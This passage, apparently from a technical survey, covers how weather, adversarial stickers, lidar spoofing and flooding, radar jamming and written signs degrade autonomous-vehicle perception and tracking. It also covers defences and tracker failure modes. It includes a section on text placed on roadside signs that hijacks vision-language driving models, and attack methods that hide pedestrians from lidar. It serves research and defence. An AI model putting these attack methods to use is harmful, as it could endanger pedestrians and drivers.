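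Artificial fog is a compromise because it has real droplets and allows some control. *Fog-FWL* (2026) describes recordings made by blowing fog from a machine between a lidar and parked target vehicles. The lidar stored the full shape of each echo, so the recordings keep a car's faint echo even when a stronger one from the fog arrives first. The dataset grades each sequence by the ratio of the object's echo with fog to its echo without. Sequences with a ratio of at least 0.70 are easy, and those below 0.40, where parts of objects start to disappear, are hard. In uniform fog, the ratio for a car 40 m away would drop below 0.40 at a visibility of about 260 m, which most drivers would not call thick fog.

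Weather chambers usually fill the whole space with even fog, whereas *Fog-FWL* aimed for patches that weaken some rays much more than others. A patch can hide the rear half of a car while leaving the front visible. Simulators that apply one value of $\beta$ to the whole scene never produce this effect, so detectors trained on their fog get no examples of it.

### Lost signal and unfamiliar data

Bad weather can lower a detector's score in two ways. It can remove the signal, so that the data contain no trace of the object, or it can leave a trace that looks unlike anything in the training data, which is a case of distribution shift. Training may reduce the loss from distribution shift, but not the loss from a missing signal.

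In *FogDrive*, Panwar and colleagues trained the same detector separately on clear scenes and on fog, which allows a rough estimate of how much of the loss in fog comes from distribution shift. In the densest fog, the camera detector trained on clear scenes scored 0.27, down from 0.69 on clear images, while the one trained on that fog scored 0.65. Distribution shift therefore accounted for about nine-tenths of the loss. The vehicles were still faintly present in the images, but the first detector had not learned to use such faint outlines. The remaining loss was mostly due to distance, since vehicles between 50 and 100 m away had less than 5% of their contrast left.

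The lidar results showed the opposite pattern. A lidar detector trained in light fog scored 0.91 in light fog and 0.755 in dense fog. Training on dense fog raised the dense-fog score only to 0.764, and training on a mixture of densities raised it to 0.783. Almost no points came back from beyond 36 m, and training cannot replace that missing data.

The camera would probably recover less on a real road than it does in the simulator. The simulator calculates each foggy pixel from a clean picture and the exact distance, without adding the photon noise of a real camera. A coat that differs from the wall by 2% is easy to detect in a noiseless image, but hard to detect when that difference is 1.3 times the noise. Some of the failure that appears as distribution shift in the simulator would be lost signal outdoors.

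Training on one kind of weather can help with others. *DriveFlow* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added only artificially snowy images to a camera detector's training and raised its average score across KITTI-C's corruptions by 14.5 points. But training on a milder form of the same weather does not always help. Li and colleagues trained L4DR on normal weather and real light snow, then tested it in real heavy snow, where it scored 30.6, compared with 31.7 for a version that had never trained on snow. Either the heavy snow left too little signal, or it differed too much from light snow for the training to carry over. Training a third version on heavy snow would show which.

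## Can someone deliberately make a system miss or misidentify an object?

Researchers have hidden stop signs from detectors with stickers, removed pedestrians from lidar data with laser pulses, and misdirected a small robotic car with a readable sign. Fog and darkness weaken a sensor's signal regardless of how the software will use it, but an attacker can look for the change that harms the software most. Such an attack endangers people only if it works at the right distance and for long enough to change what the vehicle does.

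### How small changes fool a network

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. The usual way to find one starts from the loss, a number that measures how wrong a network's answer is. A common choice is $L = -\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Training calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and then adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker leaves the weights alone and calculates the gradient with respect to the pixels. For an image $x$ of class $y$, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

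$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) \quad \text{with} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \;\text{ for every pixel } i$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change too small for people to notice. The simplest solution moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$\delta_i = \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

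Suppose an image of a stop sign has 10,000 pixels, and changing any one of them by one brightness level out of 255 changes the loss by 0.0002. Changing every pixel by two levels, each in the direction that increases the loss, raises it by 10,000 × 2 × 0.0002 = 4, and the probability of "stop sign" falls from 0.90 to below 0.02. Random noise of the same size would typically change the loss by only about 0.04, because most of the effects cancel. So a network can cope with visible speckle and still fail on a change that nobody would notice. In a real network, each pixel's effect on the loss changes as the image changes, so attackers take many small steps instead of one.

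An attacker can use the same method to make the network report a particular wrong class by lowering the loss for that class. The method can also hide an object from a detector by pushing the object's confidence score below the threshold.

Calculating the gradient requires white-box access, meaning a copy of the network. Carmakers don't publish their networks, so an attacker would normally use a black-box transfer attack, designing the example on a public model and hoping that it also fools the car's.

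### What a physical attack has to survive

An attacker at the roadside can't edit the camera's pixels one by one. A sticker can change part of a sign a great deal but leaves the rest of the scene alone, so the size limit applies to the area it covers. The pattern also has to work at every distance from which the car might detect the sign. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, summarise the usual approach as finding the patch $p$ that minimises an average:

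$$\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\,L_{\text{attack}}\big(M(p, O, s, B)\big)\big]$$

Here $M$ puts the patch on the object $O$, scales the result to $s$ pixels and places it in a background $B$. The attacker's loss $L_{\text{attack}}$ is low when the detector fails. Attackers can also average over viewing angles, brightness and the colours a printer can reproduce. A pattern that works under all these conditions is harder to find than one that works on a single image.

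Distance severely limits these attacks. In the nuScenes front camera's image, a sign 0.75 m wide is about 21 pixels across at 40 m, so details finer than 3.5 cm disappear. At 10 m the sign is 86 pixels across and those details reappear. A car travelling at 30 mph (48 km/h) and recording 12 images a second takes about 22 images as it approaches from 40 m to 15 m away, and correctly detecting the sign in a few of them may be enough to start a track.

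Attackers can hide a real object, change its class or invent an object that isn't there, and they have several ways to reach the sensors:

| Channel | What reaches the sensor | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers, posters, clothing | A printed pattern | Hide, misname or invent |
| Projectors, shadows, infrared lasers | A pattern of light or shade that leaves no mark | Hide, misname or invent |
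| Laser pulses aimed at a lidar | False echoes | Hide or invent |
| Radio waves aimed at a radar | Noise or false echoes | Hide or invent |

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) cites demonstrations of physical attacks that used shadows and infrared laser reflections. People can't see infrared light, but it can alter a camera's picture. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) investigated using electromagnetic interference, which can bypass the optics, to manipulate a lidar's output.

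A radar jammer has an advantage over the radar because its signal only has to travel one way. The radar's signal spreads out on the way to an object and again on the way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, while the jammer's signal weakens with the square. If an object and a jammer beside it are both twice as far away, the echo is 16 times weaker but the interference is only 4 times weaker. Creating a false object is harder than hiding a real one with interference, because the false echo has to match the radar's waveform and arrive with a believable delay and Doppler shift.

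### The stop-sign stickers

In the best-known physical attack, described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The network classified it as the type of sign they had chosen in all of the laboratory images and in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving vehicle. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), they had chosen a speed limit sign.

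The network was a classifier, which only has to name a sign. A car also has to find the sign in a street scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), a rebuttal from the same year, reported that the same stickers did not stop detectors from doing so. Within a year, Eykholt and colleagues had adapted their method to detectors and reported that it worked 63.5% of the time. But Wang, Luo and colleagues note that this figure covers distances of 0 to 30 feet (9 m), and a car at 30 mph needs about 15 m to brake.

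The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) nevertheless stated that the original stickers could confuse a vehicle "from any distance and viewpoint". *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. Neither paper showed how well such attacks work on cars in general.

### Traffic-sign attacks on commercial cars

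Wang, Xie and colleagues tested this on four popular cars, borrowed or rented, that read traffic signs and display them to the driver. The four came from a list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the researchers did not reveal which car they left out or which car produced each result.

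Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three, including one of those two, recognised 25 mph speed limit signs, which gave five functions to attack. The researchers reproduced three published attacks: RP2 (Eykholt's method), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). They designed each attack using two public detectors, printed the attack patterns and drove each car past them three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

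Two of the 30 combinations worked (6.67%), while the original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% on models the attacker had not used. Both successful combinations fooled the stop-sign function of the same car in all three runs, but that car recognised every altered speed limit sign. FTE failed in every test, although it had the best published record and had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its own paper.

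| Attack | Transfer success in original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars | Success per frame, white-box | Calculated success against a car with sign memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The last two columns come from a separate experiment. The researchers showed a parked car a sign for 1 to 3 seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An ordinary tracker typically keeps an undetected object for at most about 3 seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location.

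Sign memory makes hiding harder, because a single lapse in the attack lets the car store the sign. Divide the approach into $m$ segments, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let $q_j$ be the attack's success rate in segment $j$. Then

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} q_j \qquad P_{\text{invent}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - q_j)$$

With five segments and a 50% success rate in each, a hiding attack works 3% of the time and an inventing attack 97%. Averaging over frames would give 50% for both. In tests with full access to the detector, SIB's method for inventing a sign was about a third as successful per frame as its method for hiding one. Once the researchers accounted for memory, inventing had the higher success rate, at 87.6% compared with 45.1% for hiding.

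These formulas multiply success rates as if the result in each segment were independent. The same sticker in the same light probably succeeds or fails in neighbouring segments together, which would make hiding an object easier, and inventing one harder, than the formulas predict. Memory doesn't explain the pattern among the four cars either, since all six attacks failed on the one car without it and both successes were against a car that had it. The cars' detectors may differ too much from the public ones for the attacks to carry over.

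The low success rate is only somewhat reassuring because the test was limited. The researchers drove at 5 mph in bright afternoon sun on the roof of a car park. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 m at that speed, compared with about 3 seconds at 35 mph, so the test car had roughly seven times as many chances to detect and store the sign. There were also only three runs, and an attack that works half the time has a one in eight chance of failing three times in a row. The researchers tested only attempts to hide signs, although their analysis implies that false signs are the bigger threat.

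### From a fooled detector to an unsafe car

Failing to display a sign does not necessarily cause a crash. Wang, Luo and colleagues had earlier measured how such failures affect a complete driving system. They filmed altered stop signs outdoors from 45 m down to 4 m, measured how often each detector found them at each distance, and fed those rates into a simulated car with a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner and brakes. The car approached at 25, 30 or 35 mph, ten times at each speed.

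The five combinations of attack and detector had per-frame success rates of 5% to 71%, averaged over distance, but none ever made the car run the stop sign. They worked mainly at long range, and the tracker had picked up the sign by the time the car had to brake. The highest rate, 71.2% for RP2 against the detector YOLOv2, is especially misleading because most of the average comes from distances beyond 20 m, where YOLOv2 never detected even an unaltered sign. Between 5 and 10 m, it still detected the altered sign in 90% of frames.

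The researchers then redesigned the attacks for a car approaching a sign. They concentrated on distances between the point where the detector can first find the sign and the point where the car can no longer stop. They also matched the mix of apparent sign sizes to a real approach, whereas earlier attacks had treated all sizes as equally common. A sign $W$ wide at distance $D$ appears $s = fW/D$ pixels wide, where $f$ is a constant of the camera. At constant speed, the number of frames at each size is therefore proportional to $1/s^2$, so the car records far more images in which the sign appears small than images in which it appears large.

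After the redesign, the car ran the stop sign in about 70% of runs on average. The change was so large because the car's tracker drops an object only after repeated misses. One of the settings tested, taken from the Apollo driving software, requires six in a row. Against YOLOv3, the original FTE attack hid the sign in 12.7% of frames between 15 and 20 m. If each miss is independent, the probability of six in a row is $0.127^6$, or about 4 in a million. The redesigned version hid the sign in 94% of frames, which raises that probability to 69% under the same assumption. At 30 mph, violations rose from none to all ten runs.

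The redesigned FTE attack's success also depended on the car's speed. Against a newer detector, YOLOv5, it made the car run the sign in every trial at 35 mph but in only 10% of trials at 25 mph, and even that took an extra adjustment. The slower car could still stop if it detected the sign later, at a distance where the attack was weak. For the same reason, the original attack failed at every tracker setting when the simulated car could brake at 6 m/s² instead of 3.4.

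A pedestrian in a T-shirt with an adversarial pattern was in more danger than the stop-sign results suggest. Even the original shirt led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs, and the redesigned one did in 82%. YOLOv2's short range may have contributed to some of these collisions. A robotaxi with the stop sign on its map could stop there whatever its camera detects, but its map wouldn't show the pedestrian.

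Two weaknesses in the simulation bias its results in opposite directions. It drops detections at random, frame by frame, whereas real misses tend to come in runs, which would delete tracks more often. It also assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the detector, which the test on commercial cars suggests is a large advantage.

### Lidar spoofing

Spoofing means sending false signals into a sensor so that it reports things that are not there or misses things that are. A lidar measures distance by timing the echoes of its laser pulses, so a pulse from another laser can create a false point. To place that point accurately, the attacker has to know when the lidar fires, because a timing error of one billionth of a second moves the point by 15 cm. According to the survey *Navigating Threats* (2024), to create a convincing false object the attacker also has to control the number of points and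 the shape they form, and keep doing so while the car moves.

Most early experiments used one lidar model, the Velodyne VLP-16, which fires in a predictable pattern. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested nine models in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*. With better equipment, they could inject more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16, where earlier researchers had managed about 200, and form the recognisable shapes of cars and people. But the VLP-16 was the only one of the nine on which they could place a chosen pattern. Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, and an unpredictable shift of 100 billionths of a second scatters false points over 15 m. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, in which the lidar gives its pulses a pattern and checks for that pattern in the echo.

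Hiding objects required much less precision. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues flooded the lidar with rapid pulses, so it recorded random distances instead of the real surfaces. An attacker doesn't need to know the lidar's timing to do this, so varying the timing does not prevent it. The attack could remove more than 5,000 points from an area 10 m square, enough to hide five cars. IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds* reports that newer lidars deter attackers from adding false objects but not from removing real ones.

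That experiment had a range of only 10 m. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attacked a car driving at up to 60 km/h. Their roadside device found the car's lidar with an infrared camera and tracked it automatically from 110 m away. A pedestrian stood 10 m from the device, 2 m to the side of the lane. The researchers drove past four times at each speed and tested two newer lidars, the Livox Horizon and the Hesai AT128, which has pulse fingerprinting. For the AT128 they developed a second attack, which fires its strongest bursts only when the lidar scans the pedestrian.

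| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: detected without attack | Horizon: hidden at 60 km/h | AT128: detected without attack | AT128: hidden at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

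In the Horizon result, the attack hid the pedestrian in at least 96% of cases until the car was too close to stop, and higher speed did not weaken the attack. The researchers give the braking distance at 60 km/h as 20 m, and a half-second delay before braking would add about 8 m.

With the AT128, the attack hid the pedestrian 50% of the time between 20 and 30 m, but the detector missed the pedestrian 51% of the time without any attack, so that success rate shows no effect. From 50 to 70 m, the detector always found the pedestrian without the attack and never with it. In a separate test, the same method hid a car parked 12 m from a stationary lidar, another fingerprinted model, in 98% of cases. Fingerprinting is therefore not a complete defence, but the moving test did not show that an attacker can beat it all the way to the braking point.

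The researchers also attacked a small self-driving vehicle running Autoware, a free driving system. The vehicle stopped 7 m short of an inflatable car without interference, but drove into the car at 5 km/h under attack. In another test at up to 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a wall that did not exist and stayed there as long as the attack continued. Both tests used an older lidar with a predictable pattern, and the vehicle detected obstacles by lidar alone. The test site was too small for the researchers to attack a self-driving vehicle at road speed.

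The equipment is also expensive, and it follows a target only from side to side, so it needs a flat, straight road and a lidar of known height. At long range, the device for the AT128 sometimes failed to detect the lidar's pulses and then did not fire. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues regard these as engineering problems and see no major technical obstacle to an attack on a public road.

Many self-driving cars also use lidar to estimate their position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports that, in experiments on real ground vehicles, false lidar points shifted this estimate by more than 4.2 m with all three localisation methods tested. That is wider than a typical lane, so a car with this error could drive in the wrong lane even if it detected every object correctly.

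### Signs that give orders

Vision-language models can read, so an attacker can mislead them with written words, which ordinary detectors don't read. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), researchers edited photographs of streets and gave them to a driving model with the instruction to drive ahead. When the words "TURN RIGHT" appeared on a roadside billboard, the model planned a right turn. It had detected the billboard and read it correctly, but it mistook the advertisement for an instruction.

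Ignoring all text would not solve the problem, because the model has to obey some signs. In another of the edited scenes, the same model drove past a "Road Closed" sign. The researchers propose an extra step that judges whether text is relevant and safe to follow. This step led to the right action in both examples, but two examples are too few to estimate how often it would work.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested signs whose wording, colour and position they had optimised. The signs worked in up to 81.8% of cases on DriveLM, a driving agent, and up to 95.5% on a system that searches for objects in drone footage. They worked in at least 87% of cases on a small real robotic car. The attackers could not see inside the models, but they knew the operators' instructions to the models and could test signs in advance.

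A hastily written sign may not work. DriveLM stopped when someone held up a sign reading "Proceed" at a crossing full of pedestrians, but drove on when the same word appeared in slightly different colours. This sensitivity to colour is hard to explain if the model was simply obeying the text, and suggests that these attacks resemble adversarial stickers as well as false instructions. None of these experiments tested a hybrid system like Waymo's, which also has a separate stream of detected objects and a final check on the path.

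### Has anyone done this on the road?

Sceptics have reasonable grounds to doubt the threat from these attacks. Researchers carried out all the attacks above, and investigators blamed none of the crashes described earlier on an attacker. Someone who wants to cause a collision can take down a stop sign, which also endangers human drivers and requires no knowledge of neural networks. Most of the published sticker attacks failed against commercial cars.

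A handful of crashes studied for other reasons is not enough to show that no attack has ever caused a crash. Some attacks would also be hard to discover afterwards. Laser pulses leave no mark, and Burbano and colleagues assume the attacker removes the sign once it has worked. Recordings can be missing too, as the camera's images of the truck were after the Williston crash.

Even a complete record with no attacks would not show that the cars are resistant, because the record also depends on how many people have tried to attack them. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues suggest that an attacker might want to damage the technology's reputation, which throwing rocks at a car would not do. An attack that works reliably on one car, as the two successful stop-sign attacks did, could work on a whole fleet with the same software.

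### Defences and how attackers respond

Adversarial training puts attacks into the training data. At each step, the algorithm searches for the most harmful change within the limit and then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss on it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every training step includes an attack. It also prepares the network only for the kind of change used in training, so training against faint changes to every pixel does not prepare it for a bright sticker that covers a tenth of the sign. Training also cannot replace the points that lidar flooding removes. In the tests with the Horizon, the attack fully fooled the detector only when it removed about 95% of the pedestrian's points.

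Input checks look for signs of tampering before the software relies on the data. Lidar flooding produces a distinctive random scatter of points, which Sato, Suzuki and colleagues think software could easily recognise. They recommend that a car at least slow down when it detects this scatter. Slowing down would make a collision less likely, but an attacker who only wants to block a road would still succeed.

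An attacker who knows about a check can account for it when designing the attack. If $C$ measures how suspicious an input looks, the attacker minimises $L_{\text{attack}} + \lambda C$ instead of $L_{\text{attack}}$ alone, where $\lambda$ sets the weight given to avoiding suspicion. A check that stops every existing attack may therefore fail against the next one. This has already happened twice with lidar. Varying the pulse timing defeated precise injection, so researchers switched to flooding. When fingerprinting blocked most of the flooding, researchers switched to timed bursts. Manufacturers could use more complex fingerprints, but these require more laser pulses, and eye-safety limits restrict the total power.

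Comparing sensors makes an attack harder if the attacker has to fool several at once, which depends on how the software combines their readings. If the car brakes only when camera and radar agree, as the Tesla in Williston did, hiding an object from either one is enough to prevent braking. If it brakes when any one sensor detects an object, the attacker has to hide the object from all of them, but can stop the car by creating a false object in one. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on sensors, traces how hiding an object from lidar leads to a collision. In each route it describes, lidar dominates the combined result, and the attack has to continue without interruption at close range.

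Some attacks also keep the sensors in agreement. *Overview of Sensing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Technologies* (2024) describes the frustum attack, named after the wedge of space behind a box in a camera image. The attacker adds false lidar points behind a car ahead, along the same line of sight. These points fit the camera's box as well as the real ones do, so the software may place the car at the wrong distance. A radar could reveal the error, unless the attacker interferes with that too.

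Other defences compare the lidar's data with data from sensors that a laser cannot reach. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) first strengthened the attack on localisation so that it worked in cities and indoors, where earlier versions often failed. They then detected it by comparing the lidar's estimate of the vehicle's movement with that of inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation inside the vehicle. This protects the vehicle's estimate of its own position, but inertial sensors cannot detect whether a pedestrian is missing from the lidar's data.

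Zhang, Li and colleagues compare lidar scans from neighbouring vehicles to detect missing and false objects (*Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, 2023). Their method identified every type of attack they tried in a simulator. It assumes that an attacker can usually target only one vehicle at a time, although Sato, Suzuki and colleagues argue that running several devices at once would not be difficult. It also needs another suitably equipped vehicle nearby that can see the same pedestrian and provide data the first car can trust.

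## How do detection errors turn into lost or confused tracks?

A missed detection can be harmless or dangerous, depending on when it happens. If a pedestrian already has a track, the tracker predicts her position for a few frames until the detector finds her again. If she has just come into view, one miss can restart the count of detections needed before the rest of the system may use her track. False and misplaced boxes can start tracks for objects that do not exist, move a track onto a neighbouring object, or give a track a false velocity that lasts after the detector has recovered.

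### How long confirmation takes

Suppose a tracker confirms a new track only after three consecutive detections, and the detector finds the object with probability $p$ in each frame. Let $E_k$ be the average number of frames needed for $k$ detections in a row. After $k-1$ in a row, the next frame either completes the run or sends the count back to zero, so

$$E_k = E_{k-1} + 1 + (1-p)\,E_k \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad E_k = \frac{E_{k-1}+1}{p}$$

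Starting from $E_0 = 0$, this gives

$$E_3 = \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{p^2} + \frac{1}{p^3}$$

The table applies the formula to a tracker running at 10 frames a second in a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h).

| Detection probability | Average wait | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.7 frames | 0.4 s | 11 m |
| 0.5 | 14 frames | 1.4 s | 42 m |
| 0.3 | 51 frames | 5.1 s | 154 m |

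Cutting the detection probability to a third makes the wait about 14 times as long. At this speed, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² after a half-second delay needs about 79 m to stop. The last row overstates the wait for an approaching car, because the object grows in the image and becomes easier to detect. Even so, a detector that finds an object in nearly a third of frames can leave the planner without a track for several seconds.

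A tracker could instead require three detections with gaps allowed. The average wait is then $3/p$, or 10 frames at a probability of 0.3. *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule like this, with a minimum age and a minimum number of detections. Allowing gaps also creates more false tracks. If a reflection produces a false box in 10% of frames, the chance of at least three false boxes within ten frames is about 7%, compared with 0.7% for three in a row.

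### Why misses come in runs

Whatever hid the pedestrian in one frame, such as a parked van, low sun, a drop on the windscreen or a dark wall behind a dark coat, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Misses in successive frames are therefore not independent, although the formula assumes they are.

Suppose the detector finds her 90% of the time in good spells and 10% of the time in bad ones, and that the two are equally common and last several seconds. Her average detection probability is 0.5, for which the table gives a wait of 14 frames, but her actual wait depends heavily on when she appears. She gets a track after about 4 frames if she appears during a good spell, but will probably wait about 44 frames if she appears with 40 frames of a bad spell left. The car travels 132 m during that longer wait.

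Trackers also delete tracks after a run of misses. If the detector missed half of all frames independently, the chance of 60 misses in a row would be about one in a billion billion. But a lorry that blocks the view for two seconds causes 60 in a row at 30 frames a second. The detector's average recall is therefore a poor guide to how often a tracker will lose objects, which depends on how long the runs of misses are.

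### When a tracker can bridge a gap

How long a tracker should keep an object it can't detect is a matter of judgement. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites a recommendation to delete an object after 2 seconds without detection and to confirm a new one after 0.2 seconds of steady detection, but says deployed systems usually use shorter times.

During the gap, the tracker predicts the object's position from its last velocity estimate. If a pedestrian walks behind a van at 1.4 m/s for 1.5 seconds, and the track's velocity is wrong by 0.1 m/s, the prediction is 15 cm off when she reappears. The tracker will probably match her to her old track. If she instead stops behind the van and leans out 1.5 seconds later, the prediction is 2.1 m off. The tracker starts a new track for her while the old one continues across the road. The new track has no velocity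 at first, so the path predictor has no motion history to use, as happened in Tempe each time Uber's system discarded the woman's history.

Partial occlusion can distort the velocity estimate just before the object disappears and the tracker has to rely on that estimate. When a car drives behind a wall at 10 m/s, the back of its visible part moves at 10 m/s but the front stays fixed at the edge of the wall, so the centre of the box moves at only 5 m/s, as if the car were braking. If the filter fully adopts the lower speed and the car is then hidden for a second, the predicted position ends up 5 m behind the car.

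A low frame rate creates similar problems without any missed detections. A child half a metre wide who runs sideways at 3 m/s moves 10 cm between frames at 30 frames a second, so consecutive boxes have an IoU of 0.67. At 10 frames a second the IoU is 0.25, and at 5 there is no overlap. The tracker can avoid this by predicting the movement of an established track, but it has no velocity estimate for a new one. Uncertainty about position also grows quickly with the time between frames. In the motion model that Wang, Cai and colleagues use, unpredictable changes in acceleration add position variance in proportion to the fifth power of the time step, so a 50-millisecond step adds 3,125 times as much as a 10-millisecond step. Partly for this reason, they add an event camera, which records brightness changes at each pixel instead of whole frames. They keep the ordinary camera too because an event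 camera produces almost no signal from a stationary vehicle.

Identity switches often begin when two people cross paths. While one hides the other, the tracker has two tracks but only one box. If it assigns the box to the wrong track, the other track continues on prediction alone, and the two identities may be swapped when the people separate. The tracker can then briefly assign a pedestrian stepping into the road the velocity of someone walking away from it.

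### Trusting a sensor too much or too little

Even when every detection reaches the right track, the Kalman filter can give it the wrong weight. For the woman stepping off the kerb, whose predicted position had a variance of 1.0 m², the gain was 0.8 with a measurement variance of 0.25 m² and 0.2 with one of 4 m². Both gains are right if the variances are right. If fog or darkness has changed the true variance $R_{\text{true}}$ while the filter still uses the old one, the variance of the result is

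$$P_{\text{actual}} = (1-K)^2\,P_{\text{pred}} + K^2\,R_{\text{true}}$$

| True measurement variance | Variance assumed | Gain | Actual variance of the estimate | Variance the filter reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m² | 0.25 m² | 0.8 | 0.20 m² | 0.20 m² |
| 4 m² | 4 m² | 0.2 | 0.80 m² | 0.80 m² |
| 4 m² | 0.25 m² | 0.8 | 2.60 m² | 0.20 m² |
| 0.25 m² | 4 m² | 0.2 | 0.65 m² | 0.80 m² |

Trusting a degraded sensor is worse than ignoring it. The estimate in the third row has a variance of 2.60 m², compared with 1.0 m² for the prediction alone. The filter also understates this variance by a factor of 13, so the tracker may reject the next good detection as too far from the object's predicted position.

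Trusting a good sensor too little does less harm to average accuracy, but it makes the track slow to respond. Suppose a pedestrian stops suddenly and the prediction is 2 m off. In a simple filter with a fixed gain of 0.2, each frame removes a fifth of the remaining error, so the error takes ten frames to fall to about 20 cm. With a gain of 0.8, it falls below that in two frames. At 10 frames a second, a vehicle moving at 30 m/s travels 24 m in the extra eight frames.

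A fixed measurement variance cannot suit both clear weather and fog, so some trackers adjust it as they run. Wang, Cai and colleagues' filter compares each squared gap between prediction and detection with the size expected from the variances. If the squared gap is four times its expected size, the filter raises the measurement variance by 30%, and repeated large gaps can raise it to five times its starting value. The filter then divides the variance by the detector's confidence. If the variance starts at 0.25 m², the first adjustment can raise it to at most 1.25 m², but dividing by a confidence of 0.3 would then raise it to about 4.2 m².

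A pedestrian who stops suddenly also produces large gaps between the prediction and the camera's measurement, so this method gives the camera less weight just when the camera is right and the prediction is wrong. Wang, Cai and colleagues built their dataset in the CARLA driving simulator, so real night driving could produce detection errors that it doesn't contain.

### Tracking at night, in bad weather and in crowds

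Research on drones at night mostly concerns single-object tracking, in which someone marks the target in the first frame and the software follows it. *MATrack* (2025), which presents a tracker designed for the dark, reports a precision of 77.5% on UAVDark135, a set of night-time drone videos. This means the predicted centre of the target was too far from the true one in 22.5% of frames. *DPTrack* (2025) found that other trackers in very low light often confused the background with the target or lost it entirely. These videos have no matching daytime versions, so the scores do not separate the effect of darkness from that of small targets and a moving camera.

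*Dynamic-Dark SLAM* (2025) shows more directly how missed detections break tracks. In it, a robot follows several people in light and dark scenes. The tracker using an ordinary camera missed many of the people, which interrupted their tracks. The tracker using a thermal camera missed fewer and kept their identities more stable.

*Robust Single Object Tracking in LiDAR Point Clouds under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2025) tested lidar trackers on nuScenes recordings with five levels of rain, fog and snow. In rain, the BAT tracker's two accuracy scores fell from 41.1 and 43.7 to about 25 each. The scores were no worse at the highest level than at the lowest, which suggests that the levels are a poor guide to how much rain a tracker can tolerate. Fog hurt pedestrian tracking most, lowering scores by 51% to 70%. A pedestrian returns far fewer lidar points than a car, so losing the same share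 leaves far fewer points to track. The most robust tracker, MMTrack, lost only 17% to 18% in fog.

Trackers can confuse people's identities even in good conditions. As a comparison for an attack, Wang, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, filmed pairs of pedestrians whose paths crossed. When the two wore similar clothes, five trackers, including SORT and ByteTrack, gave one person the other's identity in 4% to 20% of trials. Deep SORT did so in 35% to 40%. It matches people mainly by appearance, and when two boxes overlap, each contains part of the other person. StrongSORT, a later version of Deep SORT, made no such errors in these trials. It also uses appearance, but combines it with a Kalman filter that adapts its variances.

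### Hijacking a track

Jia and colleagues were the first to attack the full chain of detector and tracker in a driving context. They argued that hiding a car from the detector for a few frames, as earlier attacks did, achieves little if the tracker keeps predicting the car's position for 60 frames. Their attack therefore exploited the tracker's error correction.

An adversarial patch on the back of a car makes the detector replace the real box with a false one slightly to the side. The false box is close enough for the tracker to match it to the car's track, so the filter registers the shift as movement and gives the track a sideways velocity. Once the patch stops working, the real box no longer fits the track's predicted position. The old track drifts out of the lane for up to 2 seconds, and the real car has no confirmed track for at least 0.2 seconds. A following car at 30 m/s covers 6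 m in those 0.2 seconds, and more if the detector misses any of the frames needed for confirmation. The reverse attack makes a parked car appear to cut in, which could cause hard braking.

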